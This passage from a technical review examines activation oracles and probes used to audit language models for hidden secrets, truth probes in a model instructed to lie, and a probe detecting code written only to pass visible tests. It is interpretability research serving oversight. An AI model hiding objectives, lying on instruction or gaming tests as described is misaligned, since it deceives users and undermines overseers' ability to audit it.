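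Torrielli and colleagues choose the temperature at which the oracle's average agreement on a few labelled secret words equals its accuracy on those words. If the oracle is right 40% of the time, for instance, they look for the temperature at which the most common answer makes up 40% of the samples on average. They report that five labelled words are enough to bring the ECE on the other words close to the lowest possible. For Gemma-3-27B, the ECE fell from 0.135 at temperature 1 to 0.124, and the lowest possible was 0.117.

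Each of the five words has its own fine-tuned model and 300 samples, so they provide more data than their number suggests. Raising the temperature can improve calibration but make the answers worse. For Qwen3.6-27B, raising it from 1 to 2 nearly halved the ECE, from 0.147 to 0.077, but accuracy fell from 22.5% to 17.2% and AUROC from 0.851 to 0.770.

Platt scaling avoids that drawback because it changes only the confidence. When the researchers fitted it on ten of the words and tested it on the other ten, it lowered the ECE of agreement at temperature 1 from 0.145 to 0.012 on Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.123 to 0.035 on Gemma-3-27B, but raised it from 0.061 to 0.094 on Qwen3-8B. When they instead split the samples at random, so that the same words appeared in both halves, Platt scaling worked on every oracle. A calibration fitted on some secrets therefore may not hold for others.

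If labeled examples are available, the probability an oracle assigns to its answer can be used instead of agreement between sampled answers. This probability ranks answers about as well as agreement does on most of the oracles. After rescaling, its calibration is also similar, and it requires one generation instead of 20. Agreement provides most of its benefit with about ten samples.

### An auditor who doesn't know the answer

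Someone auditing a real model for a hidden objective has no list of possible objectives and no labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest and most important case. They argue that the ranking of answers by confidence is what matters here, because an auditor will check the most confident answers by hand first. Answer probability and agreement, which need no labels, both ranked answers with an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every oracle.

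Even these figures depended on a known list of possible answers. The researchers took whichever of the 20 candidate words appeared first in the oracle's output as its answer, so "The secret is moon" counted as "moon". An auditor without the list would need another way to extract the answer. If the answers were whole sentences, someone would also have to decide whether "it wants to please the user" and "it favours agreeable replies" count as the same answer, and the confidence would depend on that decision.

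The researchers also used the known answers to choose a layer for three of the four oracles, picking the one where the oracle named the secret words most often. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but 6%, almost the rate of guessing, with activations from the middle. An auditor with no known secrets to test on could easily pick the wrong layer.

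An auditor also usually has one model with one secret, whereas the ECE is an average over 20. In the agreement test at temperature 1, the Gemma-2-9B oracle was right in 62% of the samples for "moon" and in none of the 300 for "wave". If the hidden word is "wave", any confidence above zero is too high, however well calibrated the oracle is on average. (The ranking of the best and worst methods is more robust, since it held in almost every case when the researchers resampled whole words.)

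Agreement between resampled answers can't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes consistently. An oracle that outputs "10" for every arithmetic problem would probably have high agreement. High agreement means that an answer is stable, and stable answers happened to be right more often on the secret-word task.

Training can create such mistakes. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained a separate oracle on each copy. The oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf" was worse at finding "leaf" than oracles trained on other models. On models that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with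 the same secret.

Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. These oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in all their training activations and was never the answer to a question. They also gave the right word a lower probability and rank, so scoring candidate words might not have fixed the problem. This failure matters if an auditor has to train an oracle on the suspect model because they have no version from before it learned its secret.

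### Filtering answers and training better oracles

Bauer and colleagues sample ten answers from the oracle and keep the result only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this filter raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the items. Only about 18% of all items had a correct answer that passed, so the filter discarded roughly three fifths of the correct answers. This may suit someone who wants a few leads worth following up. But when the oracle's answers disagree, the model may still contain hidden information that the oracle could have named.

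Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They had a language model split written reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Together with activations from more layers, more suitable text and a stronger injection, this raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but they still say that their oracles hallucinate frequently. When they trained an oracle on a narrow task, it matched a linear probe but never clearly beat it.

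Another approach is to show users what the answer relies on. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation, then give that text to a separate model, which answers the question. Users can check the reconstruction, and the method recovered the gist of the text up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best alternative. But because it works by text inversion, it is better suited to finding out what a model has read than to finding a secret stored in its weights.

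Natural language autoencoders add a different check, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Chen's alternative, which models the range of activations that fit a description, kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

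These methods reduce errors or make them easier to spot, but none trains an oracle to state how likely its answer is to be right. Jakkli and colleagues suggest training oracles to admit uncertainty. One could do this by asking for a probability with every answer and penalizing its squared error, as in the Brier score. This requires knowing which answers are right, which is easy for secret words but hard for open questions about a model's reasoning. Bauer and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to train oracles on preferred answers, because they struggled to get a language model to tell good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria.

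## Does a confident readout predict what happens when the model's activations are changed?

A correct reading from a probe, an SAE feature or an activation oracle doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Someone who wants to stop a model from lying, not just detect it, needs to know what happens when they change the information that the detector reads. A confident score may or may not predict that.

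### How information can be readable and unused

Suppose the layers after the probe do something very simple with an activation h. They compute a margin M = u·h and answer "True" if M is positive and "False" if it is negative. The probe has a weight vector w of length 1 and no constant, so its total is w·h. Ablating the probe's direction replaces h with h − (w·h)w, which changes the margin by

−(w·h)(u·w)

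The factor w·h is the probe's score, which determines its confidence. The factor u·w measures how much the later layers rely on the probe's direction, and testing the probe's accuracy cannot reveal it.

For example, let h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0), so the probe's total is 2 and its score is 0.88. One model has u = (0, 1) and another has u = (1, −1). Both have a margin of 1 and answer "True". Ablation changes h to (0, 1), which leaves the first model's margin at 1 and lowers the second's to −1. Only the second model's answer changes, although the probe gave both models the same score.

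Steering, by contrast, adds αw to the activation, which changes the margin by α(u·w) regardless of h. In this linear case, the probe's confidence predicts how much ablation will change the margin, provided the model uses the direction, but it can't predict how the effect of steering varies between inputs. Real networks aren't linear, so u effectively changes with the input, and the relation between confidence and effect has to be measured.

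### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging a property's importance by removing it from a model's activations and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. In tests on BERT, an early language model, a probe's accuracy on a property such as part of speech was not correlated with that property's importance to the task.

*Probing via Prompting* did something similar with GPT-2, whose attention mechanism has 144 units called heads. For each property, it removed the 96 heads most essential to reading that property and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Here too, probing accuracy didn't reflect how important the property was to the model's predictions. But the paper warns that removing two thirds of the heads may also remove information other than the target. An ideal ablation would remove everything the model could use to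 recover the property and leave the rest alone.

### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of an accurate truth probe's signal affect the model's output. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and had it answer "True" or "False". The probe read the layer 20 activation just before the answer and separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

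The researchers used an SAE with 16,384 features to split the probe into parts. If feature i has direction dᵢ and value fᵢ, the probe's total is roughly

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how well a feature's direction aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a small change in fᵢ changes the margin between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is small but greater than chance, which would give fewer than one shared feature in the top 100.

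They then ablated groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each one. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

An edit can also change answers by damaging the model, so the researchers checked coherence, the share of outputs that were still "True" or "False". Coherence stayed at 100% for every group, but this is a weak test, because a model that picked one of the two words at random would also score 100%. It is more reassuring that ablating 16 shared features removed only 5.7% of the activation's length and changed the next-token probabilities only slightly.

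The order of the groups held up in two further checks. Over five random seeds, ablating the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for the random ones. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The gap between shared and probe-only features is therefore smaller than it appeared from the earlier figures of 27% and 6%. Ablating more features doesn't always flip more answers. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features ablated and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the margin the other way.

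The paper's title might suggest that the probe reads something the model ignores, but the results show otherwise. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The researchers also selected features by their contribution to the probe's total, which takes into account how active each feature is as well as its alignment. This selection used no information about the model's answers, yet it flipped more of them than any other group of 16:

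| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's total |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's total | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Sensitivity of the model's output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Tiwari and colleagues say that the change in the probe runs opposite to the change in behaviour, but the group that moved the probe most also flipped the most answers. The features chosen for the output's sensitivity did no better than those chosen for alignment, so ranking features by sensitivity doesn't reliably identify what the model uses. The 12% overlap is therefore between two rankings that are both poor guides. The study does support the paper's narrower conclusion that a probe's weights alone don't show which features carry its effect on the model.

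### Why the flips do not restore honesty

Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating 16 shared features in a model told to lie made it lie more often, although one might hope that removing the right features would make it tell the truth. Across 800 statements, the ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. These figures imply that about 74 of the 90 changed answers went from correct to incorrect.

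The researchers explain that the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them lowers the margin. An edit that restored honesty would have to raise the margin for true statements and lower it for false ones, which removing a truth signal can't do. Herrmann and Levinstein's argument about informing and deceiving implies that a liar, like an honest speaker, needs to keep track of the truth.

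The imbalance between the two kinds of flip is also less striking than it looks, because the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. If flips were proportional to the original answers, about 10 of the 90 flips would have been from "False" to "True", compared with the 4 observed.

### Probes restricted to influential directions

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out why the same direction can have a large effect in one text and none in another. They measure a concept by the total probability q that the model gives to words expressing it. For a small push along a direction v, the change in q is approximately

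capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the scores of likely next words, whether or not they belong to the concept. Responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words before the push. It is 0.5 when q is a half, but only 0.03 when q is a thousandth. Alignment is the correlation between how much a word's score changes and whether the word belongs to the concept. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

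In tests on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The best direction for a concept also depended heavily on the text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers.

Ordinary probes are trained only to separate the classes, so they can put much of their weight on directions with little capacity. Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes". For each concept, they found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity over the training texts, and they projected the probe's weights onto those directions after every training step.

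A language model then judged the steered text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The median combined score was higher than with ordinary probes by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore have very different effects when used to steer the model.

The percentages measure improvement over a weak method. Steering with the difference between the two classes' average activations, which takes no training, often worked about as well as steering with the causal probes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary probes have failings than that causal probes are a useful new way to steer.

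### Errors that steering did not correct

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a probe that detects wrong answers can also help to fix them. Seven models answered 500 trivia questions, and probes predicted from the activations which answers were wrong. To steer the models, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it at the last position before the answer, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths in both directions.

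Steering corrected no wrong answer in any model at any strength. The researchers also compared the probes with the average probability of the tokens in the answer:

| Model | Answers correct | AUROC, probe | AUROC, output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
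| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence did better on five of the seven models, by up to 0.101. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which doesn't match these figures. Roy and colleagues argue that probes are still useful because they can flag a question before the model writes anything. They overstate this advantage when they say output-based methods cannot do the same, because the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer are available at the same moment. Mishra and colleagues used the entropy of those probabilities as a baseline for their physics problems.

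The paper offers two explanations for why steering failed, but its results don't show which is correct. The probe's direction may correlate with errors without causing them, or the intervention may have been applied at the wrong strength, layer or position.

Another possibility is that the model uses this direction to represent how reliable its answer is. A model that doesn't know a country's capital can't learn it from a vector that is the same for every question. Steering would at most change how confidently the model answers, and a test for corrected answers would miss that change.

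Another reason to doubt the result is that the edits may have barely changed what the models wrote. Qwen2.5-7B alone gave about 180 wrong answers, and if steering had changed them much, a few should have become right by luck. The paper doesn't report how often an answer changed at all, so its finding that no wrong answers were corrected is weak evidence about what the models use.

### When the edit fails, not the readout

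An ablation can fail to change a model's output because the model keeps the same information in more than one place. Suppose both entries of an activation store the truth of a statement, and the later layers use the larger one to compute the margin M = max(h₁, h₂) − 1. For h = (2, 2), the margin is 1. Setting either entry to zero leaves it at 1, so testing the entries one at a time would make both seem unused. Setting both to zero lowers the margin to −1.

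Language choice seems to be a strong case of a readable direction that also controls behaviour. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took the direction that best separated English from Chinese activations in Qwen 3.5-2B. Steering an English prompt along it at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in the reply Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English worked equally well.

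Yet ablating the direction in the early or middle layers had no effect on replies to Chinese prompts, 89% of whose characters were still Chinese. Only in the last layer did ablation matter, reducing the share to 17.6%. A researcher who had tried ablation at layer 18 and nothing else would have concluded that the model didn't use the direction there. The later layers can probably recover the language from other directions or from earlier tokens. (Srivastav also tried languages that share a script, and steering from English to Spanish worked too.)

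An edit can also miss the information that the readout uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's approximation kept only 26% of the probe's margin, and the rest was in the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the approximated activations but almost none on the real ones. If an edit doesn't change the readout, we can't tell from an unchanged output whether the model uses the information.

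Running the readout again after the edit is a simple check on any null result. If the readout still detects the concept, the edit has failed to remove it. If it doesn't, the concept may still survive in a form that this readout can't detect, so a new probe trained on the edited activations is a stricter test. Even if the new probe finds nothing, the edit might have been made at a layer after the model had already used the information.

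### Correcting overconfidence with a probe

Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, 2026) show how much a null result can depend on the type of edit. They had two small models solve mathematics problems and then write "yes" or "no" to indicate whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time, although many of its answers were wrong. They aimed to change "yes" to "no" for the wrong answers and keep "yes" for the right ones.

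A probe reads the activation at a token shortly before the "yes" or "no" and estimates the probability p that a confident answer is wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers. The output z of a head becomes

z′ = (1 + (g − 1)p) z

where g is a number learned for that head. With g = 0 and p = 0.9, for instance, the head keeps only a tenth of its output. If p is below 0.5, nothing changes.

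The researchers compared this with ordinary steering at the probe's layer, using the difference between the average activations for wrong answers marked "yes" and wrong answers marked "no":

| Model and method | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | – | – | 0.219 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-4B, steering | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.219 | 0.667 |
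| Qwen3-4B, rescaled heads | 82.2% | 10.8% | 0.117 | 0.903 |
| Gemma3-4B, unchanged | – | – | 0.263 | 0.768 |
| Gemma3-4B, steering | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.262 | 0.768 |
| Gemma3-4B, rescaled heads | 52.5% | 11.6% | 0.169 | 0.817 |

The percentages refer to answers that the model originally marked "yes". If Li and colleagues had tried only steering, their results would have looked like another case of detection without correction. The steering may also have been too weak, since they multiplied a vector of length 1 by at most 8, while Shafran and Geva tried strengths up to 100 on their own models.

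Changing the activations at the five tokens before the last one gave a better balance for Qwen. It changed 63.3% of the wrong answers to "no" but only 5.1% of the right ones, and lowered the ECE to 0.092. For Gemma, the same intervention changed only 9.5% of the wrong answers.

The probe's score reaches the later layers only because the researchers multiply the heads' outputs by a factor that depends on it, so the success doesn't show that the models themselves use the information about errors. Writing "no" whenever the probe's score is above 0.5 could do much the same without changing the activations. The paper doesn't include that rule among its baselines, so we can't tell how much the rescaling adds. For someone who wants more honest confidence, it may not matter how the information reaches the answer.

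### Better answers without editing activations

A readout can improve a system's behaviour even if nobody has shown that the model uses the information being read. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. It runs the model once for each answer option and trains a small neural network on the activations to predict the error in the model's probability p for that option, which is 1 − p if the option is correct and −p if it is not. At test time, it centres the predicted errors so that they sum to zero, adds them to the model's probabilities and sets any negative results to zero before rescaling.

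Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probe predicts corrections of −0.3, +0.4, −0.05 and −0.05. The new probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05, so the system now picks the second option.

On three models with about 7 billion parameters, CORAL raised accuracy by 10% and halved the expected calibration error on average. For example, DeepSeek-7B-Chat's accuracy on the RACE reading test rose from 55.7% to 73.1%. The probes also worked, though unevenly, on four benchmarks they were not trained on. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.5% on science questions but only from 44.9% to 45.7% on mathematics.

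Miao and colleagues call this steering, but they change only the final probabilities, so the result isn't evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. If anything, it suggests that the model leaves some of that information unused, because a probe couldn't improve answers that already reflected everything the activations contain about which option is correct. The probe was also trained on at least 8,400 labelled questions, so part of the gain may come from what it learned about the task from those labels.

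The researchers edited activations in a separate experiment by ablating 300 SAE features one at a time, which changed ECE by about 0.0001 on average. Steering with the best 128 together made accuracy and calibration slightly worse. They conclude that information about correctness is spread over many features, which fits the success of probes that combine the whole activation. But we would also expect single ablations to have little effect if other features carried the same information.

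Confidence estimates can also help decide whether to act on a model's output. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that call software tools, where a wrong call might delete a user's files. Its method, MICE, decodes text from each layer's activations as if that layer were the last. It then trains a classifier to predict whether the tool call is correct, using each text's similarity to the final call and the probability the model assigned to that call. The idea is that a call that took shape gradually may deserve more trust than one that changed in the last few layers.

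The system makes a prediction only if its estimated probability of being correct is above the same threshold as for the invented truth probe. That threshold is 0.5 when a wrong prediction does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 0.9 when it does nine times as much harm.

The researchers tested three Llama models on calls to 50 tools. They compared MICE with the model's own probability, recalibrated on the same labels, which makes the comparison fair. At the 0.5 threshold, the better version of MICE led to significantly better decisions for all three models. At 0.9 it did so for two, and when mistakes did little harm it made no significant difference. The recalibrated probabilities were about as well calibrated as MICE, so the gain came from MICE being better at telling good calls from bad ones.

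The model's own probability was still the most important input to the classifier. On tools absent from its training data, MICE lost its advantage and did about as well as the recalibrated probability. As with CORAL, nobody changed any activations, so the experiment shows that the readout is useful to the system around the model but does not show what the model does with the information.

### Plotting confidence against effect

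All of these experiments report averages over many inputs. A user looking at one input wants to know whether an edit along the probe's direction will change the output more if that input scored 0.95 than if it scored 0.6.

To answer this, researchers would need to record the calibrated confidence on every input in a held-out set, edit the activation along the readout's direction, and plot the confidence against the resulting change in the margin between the possible answers. Counting flipped answers would be too crude, because an answer flips easily when its margin is close to zero. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, ablating the same shared features flipped 24% of answers about Spanish translations and none about classes of animals, probably because the margins for animals were larger.

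A rising curve might show only that larger edits have larger effects, because ablation removes (w·h)w, which is longer when the probe is more confident. Each edit therefore needs a control of the same length in a random direction, as in Srivastav's experiments. Steering every input by the same amount avoids this problem, but in the linear case at the start of this section it would produce a flat line even for a direction that the model relies on.

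None of the studies above makes this plot. Shafran and Geva come closest: they compare the predicted change in the model's output with the observed change and find close agreement. But they base their prediction on the model's gradients, which describe how the later layers respond to a small change in the activations, rather than on a readout's confidence.

Li and colleagues provide a weaker hint. For Qwen, their probe was worst at separating right from wrong answers at the third of the tokens before the "yes" or "no", and their intervention achieved nothing there. But the probe's score sets the strength of the intervention, so a poor probe would make the intervention fail regardless of what information the model uses to answer.

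A readout's confidence is probably only loosely related to the effect of changing the activations. A linear probe's score depends on w·h, while the effect of pushing the activations depends on capacity, responsiveness and alignment, which all vary with the text. Two inputs can have the same score and differ in all three. Confidence would still predict the effect if these three quantities happened to rise and fall with confidence, but that would have to be checked separately for each readout and type of edit.
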